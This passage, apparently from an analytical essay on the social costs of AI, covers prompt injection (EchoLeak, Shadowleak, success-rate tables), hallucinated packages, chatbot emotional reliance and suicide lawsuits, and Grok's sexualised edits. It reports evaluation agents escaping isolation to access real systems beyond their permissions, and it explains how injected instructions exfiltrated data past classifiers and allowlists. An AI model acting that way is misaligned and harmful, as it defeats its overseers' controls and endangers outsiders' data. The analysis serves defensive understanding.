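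OpenAI has since told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that its agents accessed data on at least five government websites there, and that it has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of security incidents involving its agents. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* adds that the company is spending more than US$500,000 a day to search its records for further cases. OpenAI pays for that search itself, but the staff time spent at Hugging Face and Services Australia is an external cost unless OpenAI compensates them, and nobody seems to have added up the hours across all the organisations affected.

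Anthropic and AISI had incidents similar to OpenAI's. Anthropic disclosed in July that three of its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity evaluations, and a review in September found a fourth incident, from January, according to Mint. AISI's incident also happened that July, during its own cyber testing.

No customer had bought anything in these cases, so there was no price that could have included the cost. But Pigou's comparison of private and social yields applies to spending on research as well as on products. OpenAI stood to gain from the evaluations, and Hugging Face bore part of the cost.

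The models ran with reduced safeguards and many of the tasks were about hacking, so these conditions may not be typical. The Medicare agent's task, however, could have come from any health economist. That agent did lack the safeguards that OpenAI's public models typically have, but this strengthens the case that harm doesn't appear only once models are built into products. Developers usually add safeguards when they launch a product, so an agent with a route to real systems may be more dangerous before the launch than after it.

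An agent counts as deployed here if it can reach real people or real systems. The Medicare agent could, although OpenAI had not released it. The Hugging Face agents are a harder case because OpenAI meant to keep them isolated and never decided to deploy them. Outsiders were exposed to them once that isolation failed. A commercial launch can expose many more people, but an agent can harm outsiders without one.

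Least privilege limits harm only while the system that enforces it works, and the agents at Hugging Face used access that nobody had granted them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs before the breach that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Developers who rely on isolation to protect outsiders therefore need to test the isolation as thoroughly as they test the model.

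## Security costs of connecting models to other software

An agent can also do harm with permissions its user meant it to have, if it reads text written by a stranger. An email assistant has to read the inbox, and anyone who knows the address can put text there. A successful prompt injection makes the assistant follow the stranger's instructions using the user's permissions, which the stranger does not have. Engineers knew about this kind of failure decades before language models existed.

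### A program with two masters

Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, describes a compiler (a program that translates source code for a computer to run) at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. The company had given the compiler special permission to write to a protected directory, where it kept statistics about its own use. The compiler also wrote debugging output to any file the user named. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. He didn't have permission to overwrite that file, but the compiler did, so its output destroyed the billing records.

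Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it held authority from two sources and could not keep them apart. He looked for the faulty code and found none. The lines that wrote the debugging output had been correct until someone added the permission.

His remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. The user gives the compiler a token for the output file. If the user doesn't have permission to write to the billing file, he has no token for that file to give the compiler.

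An email assistant is a confused deputy, and an attacker can also give it a new task. The user could misdirect the compiler but could not do this, because the compiler treated the user's input only as a file name. A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the stranger's email as one sequence of text. Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that models cannot reliably judge an instruction by where it came from. He coined the term "prompt injection" after SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a field meant for data, such as the name field of a web form. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately, but nobody has found an equally reliable way to separate instructions from data inside a language model.

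### Three conditions for stealing data

Willison argues that an attacker can easily steal data through an agent that combines three things:

- access to private data
- exposure to content that an attacker could have written
- a way to send information out

Reading private files, reading text from strangers and sending messages are each harmless alone. A program that reads only its owner's files never reads an attacker's text. One that reads only public web pages may pick up a malicious instruction, but it has no secrets to reveal. One that can only send messages has no secrets and reads no attacker's text. Two of these abilities together are still fairly safe. An assistant that reads both private files and strangers' emails but can't send anything might mislead its user, but it can't pass private information to the stranger.

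Secrets can leak in ways that are hard to notice. When a program loads an image from a web address, the server at that address receives the whole address, including any secret the model has written into it. The same happens when the user clicks a link.

The conditions cover theft only. An injected instruction to empty the inbox needs no way out, just permission to delete.

None of the three conditions is a feature of the trained network. The product's designer usually decides to connect the model to the files, the inbox and the web. Sometimes the user does, because the Model Context Protocol, a standard for plugging tools into models, lets people combine tools from suppliers who never considered the combination. Willison points out that GitHub's official tool for this protocol met all three conditions by itself, because it could read public comments that anyone can file, open private code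 and publish changes.

He lists 14 earlier cases from April 2023 to February 2025, in products including ChatGPT, Slack and Amazon Q. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route through which data left. That stops the theft, but the model remains as easy to misdirect as before, so the next feature that can send data out may make theft possible again.

### EchoLeak

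Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their emails and files and passing whatever looks relevant to a language model. Companies buy it for that search, but the search can also put an outsider's email in the same prompt as a confidential plan. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs how researchers at the security company Aim Security showed in January 2025 that an outsider could exploit this.

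An attacker sends an employee an email that contains disguised instructions. Later, the employee asks Copilot an ordinary question. Copilot's search retrieves the email along with internal documents, and the model follows the instructions by writing confidential details into a web address in its answer. The employee's software automatically loads an image from that address, which sends the details to the attacker. The employee doesn't have to click anything and sees at most a broken image.

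The attack got past three Microsoft defences. A classifier that scanned incoming text for injected instructions missed the attacker's instructions. A filter that removed outside links from answers failed to recognise the attacker's link. A list of approved web domains was meant to keep the software from contacting a stranger's server, but it included a Microsoft Teams service that fetches outside pages to preview them, and this service passed the request on. The attack therefore used two confused deputies. Copilot read files for someone with no right to see them, and Teams contacted a server that the employee's software was not allowed to contact.

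Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, a month before the public heard of it, and knew of no attack on customers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection causing concrete data theft in a product already in use. That claim is hard to reconcile with Willison's list, and only researchers are known to have used EchoLeak. *Trust No AI* (2024) also describes an earlier leak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which Microsoft fixed in July 2024, although that leak required the victim to click a link.

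Shadowleak, a related flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, was harder for a victim to detect. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* explains that the agent reading the user's Gmail ran on OpenAI's servers, so the stolen data left from there and the employer's own monitoring could miss it. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, and there is no public evidence of victims here either.

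### How often attacks succeed

A success rate for prompt injection means little without the number of attempts, the setting and the safeguards. The newest independent comparison, from December 2026, comes from Gray Swan, a security company that runs public attack competitions. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports its results for several models, and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports the result for one more model.

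Developers have also reported results for other settings. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the July figures Anthropic published from a Gray Swan benchmark. VentureBeat gives Anthropic's February results for Claude Opus 4.6 when the model controlled a screen, and a later VentureBeat article covers tests of Opus 4.8 against an attack tool that adapts to the model's responses.

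| Model | Setting | Attempts | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan, December 2026 | up to 15 | 2.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Gray Swan, December 2026 | up to 15 | 64.7% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Gray Swan, December 2026 | up to 15 | 94.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark, July 2026 | 1 | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark, July 2026 | up to 15 | 2.0% |
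| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan benchmark, July 2026 | up to 15 | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding | 1 | 7.03%, or 2.09% with safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Controlling a screen | 1 | 17.8% without safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Controlling a screen | up to 200 | 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards |

The July and December benchmarks may be different versions, so these figures can't be used to rank Opus 5 against Argon. In the December test, attacks succeeded about 41 times as often against Nemotron as against Argon, so a deployer's choice of model matters a great deal. The setting also matters, since Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, even without safeguards, but usually failed to resist attacks when it controlled a screen.

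Repeated attempts explain why a low rate can still be too high. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong attack on an older model succeeded 4.7% of the time. Gray Swan measured success rates of 33.6% after 10 attempts and 63% after 100. If attempts on the same target were independent, those rates would be 38% and 99%. The measured rates are lower because the 4.7% is an average over easy and hard targets, and a target that has withstood 50 attempts will probably withstand the next.

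Attackers can also spread their attempts over many people. At a success rate of 0.2% per attempt, a message that reaches 100,000 assistants would misdirect about 200 of them on average, whether or not the attempts are independent. This estimate assumes that real attacks succeed as often as the benchmark's. To steal data, the attacker would also need the misdirected assistants to have access to something worth stealing and a way to send it.

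Users might not notice that their agent has been compromised. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out that users tend to see only an agent's final answer, which need not mention what else it did. Their competition asked attackers to hide the attack as well as carry it out. The 464 participants launched more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, and every model was compromised at least once (Dziemian, 2026, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*).

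Even a measured attack success rate of zero should be treated with some suspicion. Anthropic paid an outside firm to test the automatic safety check that now replaces most approval requests in Claude Code. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each and recorded no successful attack. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed his own attack, which succeeded in roughly 60 to 80% of a small number of tries (Heaton, 2026, *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*). If 72 randomly chosen scenarios produce no failure, the true failure rate among scenarios of that kind could still be about 4%, and attackers can also invent kinds of attack that the test didn't include.

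The same problem affects Anthropic's result for Opus 5 in web browsers. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks across 129 scenarios. This improves on earlier models, but the result covers only those scenarios in Anthropic's own software. Collecting more attacks may not solve the problem either. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports research in which training on more injection attacks made agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection may contain one attack repeated many times.

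### Packages that do not exist

A coding assistant can let an attacker in without reading anything the attacker wrote. Most programs rely on packages, which are pieces of code that anyone can install by name from open registries. Models sometimes write code that calls for a package nobody has published. Normally the installation fails and the programmer looks for something else. But anyone can register an unused name, so an attacker who knows which names models tend to invent can publish malicious code under one of them. The installation then succeeds, and the programmer sees no error message to reveal the mistake.

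Spracklen and colleagues measured the problem in *We Have a Package for You!* (2025) by having 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. Of the 2.23 million package references in the output, 19.7% pointed to packages that did not exist, with 205,474 different names among them. The average rate was at least 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. When the researchers repeated prompts that had produced an invented name, 43% of the names came back in all ten repetitions. This repetition makes the attack practical, because the attacker has to guess the name in advance.

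Those models are now well out of date, and the rates for current ones may be much lower, but an attacker needs only a few names that recur.

Bar Lanyado, a security researcher, had already tried the idea by registering an empty package under a name that models kept inventing. He counted more than 30,000 downloads in three months. He also found that Alibaba had put the command to install it in the public instructions for one of its projects. Anyone who followed those instructions would have installed his package, even if they had never used a coding assistant.

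### Sound parts and an unsound whole

Components that each work as intended can still fail in combination. Neumann and Singh (2026) call such compounding interactions a cascade in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*. In their invented example, an employee tells her company's support chatbot that she feels overwhelmed. One component retrieves her recent messages about deadlines and late nights. A second, from an outside supplier, classifies the case as a mental health crisis, and a third writes a reply suited to a crisis. The company ends up with a formal report about an employee who may only have had a stressful day.

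An auditor who checked the parts separately could pass them all. The search found relevant messages, the classifier gave a defensible reading of them, and the reply suited that reading. Each supplier sees only its own component, so none can notice the escalation. EchoLeak was also partly a cascade. The injection classifier and the link filter failed, but the Teams preview and automatic image loading worked as designed.

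Aviation has dealt with system-level faults for longer than the AI industry has. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) describe the rule that such faults need tests of the whole system. They name integration failures as primary contributors to the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people, so even an industry with this rule can fail to follow it.

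Davis and colleagues screened 4,259 documents and found 58 about AI audits that examine how a system's parts work together. About two thirds of these proposed or outlined an audit method rather than applying an existing one. Davis and colleagues also cite a count by Rismani and colleagues, in which 57.3% of measures for responsible AI targeted the model and 3% targeted the full system. Their own search ended in November 2024, before most of today's agents existed, so the balance may have shifted since.

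A system with ten optional components takes a lot of work to test as a whole, because the components allow 1,024 combinations and a supplier can change or withdraw one at any time. Belo, an Argentine financial technology company, lost its access to Claude without warning. Davis and colleagues report that this disrupted more than 60 downstream accounts, and that Belo's only recourse was an online form. The disruption happened without a break-in because Belo depended on a component it did not control.

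### Who bears the cost

A company whose assistant leaks its secrets can blame the seller, or itself for ignoring the risk. But its mailboxes also hold suppliers' prices, applicants' CVs and customers' complaints, so a leak would harm the people who sent those too. If a coding model invents a package name and an attacker registers it, the malicious package can harm everyone who installs the finished software and create extra work for the volunteers who have to clean up.

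A company has less incentive to choose the safer setting when some of the losses from an attack would fall on others. Reddy and Gujral mention that Microsoft's fixes reportedly included options to keep Copilot from using outside emails in some contexts. In an invented example, such a restriction costs a company $10,000 a year in less useful answers and prevents $15,000 in expected losses, $6,000 for the company and $9,000 for its correspondents. The company and its correspondents would gain $5,000 in total from the restriction, but the company itself would lose $4,000, so it lets Copilot keep using the emails. Nobody has good figures for the real amounts, since neither EchoLeak nor Shadowleak has any known victims.

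Deployers may also get less protection than a developer's results suggest. NeuralTrust, a security vendor, notes that Opus 5 did consistently better on safety measures when it ran with the instructions from Anthropic's own app than when other companies' software called it directly. Anthropic advises those companies to add comparable safeguards, and their users depend on them to do so.

### What is new about it

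Much of this is ordinary software insecurity. Hardy's compiler confused two sources of authority in the 1970s, and attackers were publishing malicious packages under misspelled names before anyone used a coding model. Least privilege, which means giving each program only the access it needs, helps against all of these problems. The vendors' fixes were mostly ordinary too, such as blocking a link or shortening a list of approved domains.

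Language models are new in that they take instructions and data through the same channel, and an attacker's code can be plain English. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports figures that OpenAI published in October 2026, in which GPT-6 Sol was 99.99% robust to direct attacks and 97.13% robust to attacks through outside content. The failure rate was therefore nearly 300 times higher for attacks through outside content. A programmer who fixes an SQL injection hole can show that the same input will never again run as a command, but a developer who trains a model against prompt injection can show only that attacks succeed less often. The Decoder reports that OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved.

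Designers can get firmer guarantees from controls outside the model. Microsoft's FIDES method, as described in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, uses fixed rules to control the flow of information and block injections. This resembles Hardy's tokens because what the agent may do depends on where the information came from, not only on how the model interprets it. Strict rules also block some useful actions. An assistant barred from acting on outsiders' emails, for example, cannot accept their meeting invitations by itself.

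### Defenders use the same tools

AI also finds security flaws that people have missed, which creates a positive externality. When someone fixes one of these flaws in a widely used open-source package, everyone who relies on the package is safer, whether or not they paid for the search.

In August 2025, automated systems worked on open-source software with deliberately planted flaws in the final of a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. They found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43, and also found 18 real ones. That December, Stanford and Gray Swan published a study of penetration testing, in which experts try to break into a network with its owner's permission. According to Gray Swan's *Latest News*, purpose-built agents can outperform most human professionals at penetration testing.

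A model that can find security flaws can help attackers as well as defenders. Finding a flaw doesn't protect users until a maintainer, who may already have a backlog of AI-written bug reports, writes a fix and users install it. AI developers can favour defenders to some extent. NeuralTrust reports that Opus 5 is nearly as good as Anthropic's Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities but well behind it at exploiting them. Anthropic lets every customer use Opus 5 to look for flaws in source code but still blocks searches for flaws in compiled programs. This favours owners of commercial software, because they have the source code and outsiders usually have only the compiled version. It gives open-source projects no such advantage, because attackers can read their source code too.

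## Effects on users and the people around them

Some harms develop over weeks or months, without an attacker or a faulty command, as people get used to a product and find uses for it that its designers did not plan. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes people turning to ChatGPT for life advice, coaching and emotional support as well as for search, coding and writing. A test of one question and one answer can't show the effects of such a habit over time.

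### How long use changes a product

A language model bases each reply on the conversation so far, so its hundredth reply draws on much more earlier text than its first. OpenAI admits that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade in long ones. For example, ChatGPT may correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but many messages later give an answer that its safeguards should have stopped.

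If nothing carries over between conversations, a chatbot treats a user who disclosed suicidal intent yesterday like any other user. Memory across conversations could fix this, but a chatbot that remembers users' troubles may also feel more like a friend, and people may become more attached to it.

Commercial incentives can strengthen the attachment. People who use a product often are more likely to keep paying for it. Developers may also train models on users' ratings, which can reward flattery, as OpenAI found with a 2025 update to its GPT-4o model. OpenAI says it does not try to hold people's attention or measure success by time spent. But if the replies that people rate highly also keep them talking, training on ratings will lengthen conversations even if no one intends it.

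Suppose a user lets his friendships lapse because a chatbot is easier company. Any loneliness he failed to foresee is an internality, while his friends' loss of his company is an externality. Most researchers have measured only the users, so the evidence on internalities is much better.

### The OpenAI and MIT trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known experiment on emotional reliance, a joint project of OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which paired text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice with open-ended, personal or non-personal topics.

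The table shows the main results, adjusted for people's starting scores. Loneliness is scored from 1 to 4 and emotional dependence from 1 to 5. The last row is a regression slope, so its size can't be compared directly with the group differences above it.

| Comparison | Assigned at random? | Loneliness | Emotional dependence | Problematic use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice instead of text | Yes | −0.04 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
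| Expressive voice instead of text | Yes | −0.03 | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| Personal instead of open-ended topics | Yes | +0.03 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| More time per day | No | +0.03 | +0.10 | +0.04 |

The differences between groups are tiny, at most about a tenth of a point. The voice results also control for daily usage time, although the voice itself affected how long people talked. People using the expressive voice averaged 6.16 minutes a day, compared with 4.35 for those using text, so the table leaves out any harm caused by the extra minutes.

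The last row is the most worrying and the hardest to interpret. People who talked longer ended the month lonelier and more dependent, and they socialised less. But nobody assigned them to talk longer, so chatting may have made them lonelier, or they may have chatted more because something else, such as a breakup during the month, had left them lonely. Adjusting for loneliness at the start does not rule out the second explanation.

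Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly across all the groups. The trial had no comparison group without a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain both changes. The average participant also talked for only 5.32 minutes a day, barely more than the minimum, so the trial provides little evidence about people who confide in a chatbot for hours every night.

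### What happens when people stop

A smaller trial did include a comparison group that didn't use a chatbot. Its researchers assigned 183 people either to chat with an AI companion or to play word games every day for 21 days. They found no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships, according to a summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). With so few people, they would probably have missed a small effect.

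Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, instead took AI away from people who already used it. They paid 625 ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants for either one or fourteen days, assigned at random. Software blocked more than thirty assistants. About 84% of participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity rather than company.

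Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group, enough to move an average person past about 4% of the others. The two-week group also met more people face to face, and its working time did not change significantly. Two weeks after the experiment, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations, although only 442 people answered that survey. Zhao and colleagues found no significant effect on mood or broader wellbeing.

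This is better evidence of causation than the last row of the table, because participants were randomly assigned to give up AI for either a day or a fortnight. But they knew which group they were in, which could have biased their answers. The study also left out people who were unwilling to give up AI for $40 a week, and AI may affect those people most.

Participants' comments suggest a mechanism. In 7.7% of the responses from the two-week group, people mentioned turning to friends, relatives or colleagues with requests they would otherwise have taken to AI. If so, ordinary chatbot use also affects the people whom users no longer ask. It may spare a busy colleague some interruptions but leave an isolated parent with fewer phone calls. Zhao and colleagues surveyed only the users, so the size of this externality, and whether it is a net cost or benefit, remain unknown.

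Companion apps may affect people differently from assistants. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports a survey of 1,182 users of Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters. Sustained companionship predicted lower wellbeing about a year later, and less contact with other people accounted for the link. But only 439 people answered the second survey. The researchers corrected for the dropouts statistically, but that correction can't show whether people withdrew from others because of the chatbot or turned to it after withdrawing. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) describes earlier findings that a companion relieved loneliness for a while, but continued use then deepened people's disconnection from others. Both effects could be real, and a trial of three or four weeks might detect only the first.

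It is also unclear what researchers should measure. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) compared existing scales of AI dependence with young adults' own accounts of whether they depended on AI. The two did not match well, particularly on time spent. Zhao and colleagues likewise found that daily hours did not predict how much people benefited from stopping, but the age of their account did. A regulator who used hours as a warning sign could therefore easily identify the wrong people.

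### OpenAI's weekly figures

Averages can hide severe harm to a few people. The first column of figures below comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). The second column is based on ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users, as reported in Zeff's *OpenAI says over a million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025).

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number |
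|---|---|---|
| Explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |

The categories overlap, so adding them up would count some people twice. OpenAI also warns that detecting rare conditions produces false alarms. Suppose 700 users in a million show signs of psychosis, and a classifier catches 99% of them but wrongly flags one in a thousand of everyone else. It will flag 693 people correctly and 999 wrongly. A less sensitive classifier could miss many people who are unwell, so the true figures might be higher or lower.

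Even perfect counts would not show whether ChatGPT caused any of this distress. People have suicidal thoughts and psychotic episodes without chatbots, and many of 800 million people would have them in any week. Some may have told ChatGPT about them because it was available at any hour, and it may have helped. To estimate the effect, researchers would need to know how the same people, or very similar ones, would have fared without ChatGPT. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says research on whether chatbots encourage delusional thinking is still emerging.

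The counts show how many people could be affected if ChatGPT responds badly. OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 reduced responses that fell short of its standards by 65 to 80% across these areas. In difficult conversations about emotional reliance, its automated tests scored the new version at 97% and the previous one at 50%. OpenAI wrote the standards and ran the tests itself, and the clinicians it consulted agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time about whether a response was desirable. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes the tests for emotional reliance and mental health as new, although ChatGPT had been public for almost three years by then.

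### What the families claim

In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. They accuse the company of selling a defective product and failing to warn parents of known dangers. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death and attributes it at least partly to his misuse of the product, according to Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*. The company also claims he told ChatGPT that his suicidal thoughts had begun years before he first used it. The chat records cited in OpenAI's filing remain under seal, so outsiders can't easily check either account.

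IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* reported at least 18 related suits in a coordinated California proceeding by June 2026. That month, Florida became the first US state to sue OpenAI, alleging that it had concealed serious risks. Kristie Carrier, whose daughter Alice died at 24, also sued. She claims that Alice first asked ChatGPT about computers and games consoles and later expressed suicidal thoughts to it about 41 times, and that OpenAI never alerted anyone.

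Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits on one day in October. The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, filed one of them. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports their claim that he had used ChatGPT only occasionally for nearly three years, until he began asking it about philosophy in January 2026. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports other parents' claim that ChatGPT planned a reduction in their daughter's anti-seizure medication.

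These are one side's allegations. Chat records could show what ChatGPT wrote, but they can't by themselves show what the person would have done otherwise. The number of suits doesn't measure how often such deaths occur, because it also depends on publicity and on how many families find a lawyer.

If the claims are true, the person who died bore the greatest harm. "Internality" describes that harm poorly, because the word implies that the person could have weighed the cost, and a 15-year-old or a person in crisis may not be able to. If OpenAI concealed a danger, as Florida alleges, the users also have a complaint against the seller. The relatives' loss is an externality, even where a parent paid for the account.

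In August 2025, OpenAI made a similar distinction in its own policy. Its staff reviewed conversations in which users seemed to be planning to harm others, and could refer an imminent threat to the police, but OpenAI did not refer cases of self-harm, to protect users' privacy. The policy did not include warning the family, and the Carrier and Habib families both complain that nobody warned them. But at the rate OpenAI reported, a system that contacted someone about every user with signs of suicidal planning would send over a million alerts a week, some of them mistaken, and people who knew about it might stop confiding in anyone. OpenAI said it was exploring a narrower option that would let users choose a trusted contact in advance.

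### Grok's image edits

The clearest harm to non-users came from altered photos. Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has a public account on X, the social network xAI owns. A user could reply to someone's photo, mention the account and ask for a change, and Grok would post the altered image publicly. From late December 2025, huge numbers of users asked it to undress women, and sometimes children.

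Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, report for the New York Times that interest exploded on 31 December, when Musk shared an image of himself in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before. There are two main estimates of how many were sexualised:

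- The Times used two AI models to find women and sexual content in 525,000 of the images, and checked a selection by hand. It estimated that at least 41% of all the images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.
- The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign and research group, took a random sample of 20,000 images over eleven days. AI-assisted analysis classed 65% as sexualised, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* sets out. Scaled up to 4.6 million images, that makes about three million.

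The CCDH figure is higher partly because it includes men and children. It also counts anyone in underwear or swimwear, including people who may have asked for the picture themselves, so it is not a count of victims. CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and extrapolated to more than 23,000. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) gives 23,000 as a minimum, but the sample does not support that, because sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

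None of this required a new capability. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) examines a board on the forum 4chan where people request such images and others make them. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest sites for sexual fakes, hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) cites a May 2025 report by the news site 404 Media that Grok would already remove women's clothes publicly on X.

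X made the same thing far easier, because users could make the request in one line under a photo already on the screen, without finding a specialist site, saving the photo or learning a tool. For *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok's account in late December and on 1 January. About 93% were replies to someone else's post, although this includes requests of every kind. In a separate sample of 20,000 images, only 6% showed public figures, so most of the people shown were probably ordinary users or minor influencers.

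Replying in public caused further harm. The person in the photo and her followers could see the altered version, and other users could see which requests worked. The Guardian describes a sample of about 500 posts, collected by a doctoral researcher at Trinity College Dublin, in which users coached one another on how to word requests. Nearly three quarters of those posts asked for nonconsensual images of real women or minors. A private tool would have produced some of the same pictures, but it would not have shown them to other users and led those users to make more.

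On 8 January, X limited Grok's image creation to people who paid for certain features, and the number of images dropped significantly. This suggests that easy access had mattered a lot, although the public outcry may also have discouraged some users. About a week later, X said it would stop its Grok account from showing real people in revealing clothing. At first, the rule did not cover Grok's own app and website.

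The model also contributed to the harm. *UK regulator reviews X's compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026) says Reuters found that Grok continued to make sexualised images even when users told it that the subject had not consented. Narayanan and Kapoor's point that a model can't determine whether the person shown has consented does not apply in those cases, because Grok needed no extra context to refuse.

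The gains and losses went to different people, as Pigou's comparison predicts. X's head of product announced on 6 January that the site had just had its highest engagement ever, though he did not mention the images. The women did not share in that gain. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in the CCDH sample were still accessible on 15 January, and that images stayed available at their direct web addresses after the posts were gone.

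X also overlooked the combination in the risk assessments that the European Union requires of very large platforms. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports mentioned or assessed Grok as a potential risk, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". The European Commission's investigation was still open in early December 2026. Britain's regulator, Ofcom, reported in October in *Monitoring X’s response to hate and terror content, and Grok investigation latest* that it had gathered extensive evidence but had not yet decided whether X had broken the law.

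### When everyone's writing improves in the same way

Help that is good for each user can also do collective harm. For *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked about 300 people to write an eight-sentence story. Some could take one idea from GPT-4, some could take up to five, and the rest worked alone. Another 600 people rated the stories by writers who could take up to five ideas as 8.1% more novel than those by unaided writers, and the least creative writers gained the most. But the stories written with AI help also resembled one another more, with similarity rising by 10.7% when writers could take one idea.

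Each writer gains from accepting the model's idea and has no reason to consider how doing so affects the full set of stories. A rival who earns less because her story no longer stands out suffers a pecuniary externality, while a reader who keeps meeting the same plot suffers a non-pecuniary one. The reader's loss may be small for holiday stories, but similar losses may be more serious for research proposals, where a funder wants some people to try ideas others have not thought of.

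Later work shows that the result depends on the product. Padmakumar and He (2024), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, had people write argumentative essays with help from one of two models. Essays became more alike with InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback, but not significantly so with the basic GPT-3. Training a model to be helpful may therefore also make its suggestions less varied.

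Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2025) found nearly the opposite in *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*. More than 800 people thought of unusual uses for everyday objects after seeing examples from earlier participants, from ChatGPT or from both. When many of the examples came from AI, the group's ideas became more varied, but individual ideas were no more creative. One likely reason is that these people saw AI ideas among other examples, whereas Doshi and Hauser's writers could build a story directly on an idea from GPT-4.

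A developer could miss either effect by checking outputs one at a time. Skumanich and Kim (2026), in *Post-Deployment Observability as a Foundation for Well-Being-Aligned Human–AI Co-Evolution*, describe a hypothetical writing assistant that serves several teams in one organisation. Each team finds its texts appropriate and helpful, and only someone who reads documents from different teams notices that unrelated ones now share the same structure.

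## Costs to shared information and public institutions

Some people can't skim or ignore AI-assisted writing because their job is to check it. A judge has to look up the cases cited in a brief, and the maintainers of free software have to test each report of a security flaw. AI has made these documents much easier to write but has done much less to make them easier to check. The extra checking falls on people who had no say in whether the writer used AI.

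### Three minutes to write, an hour to check

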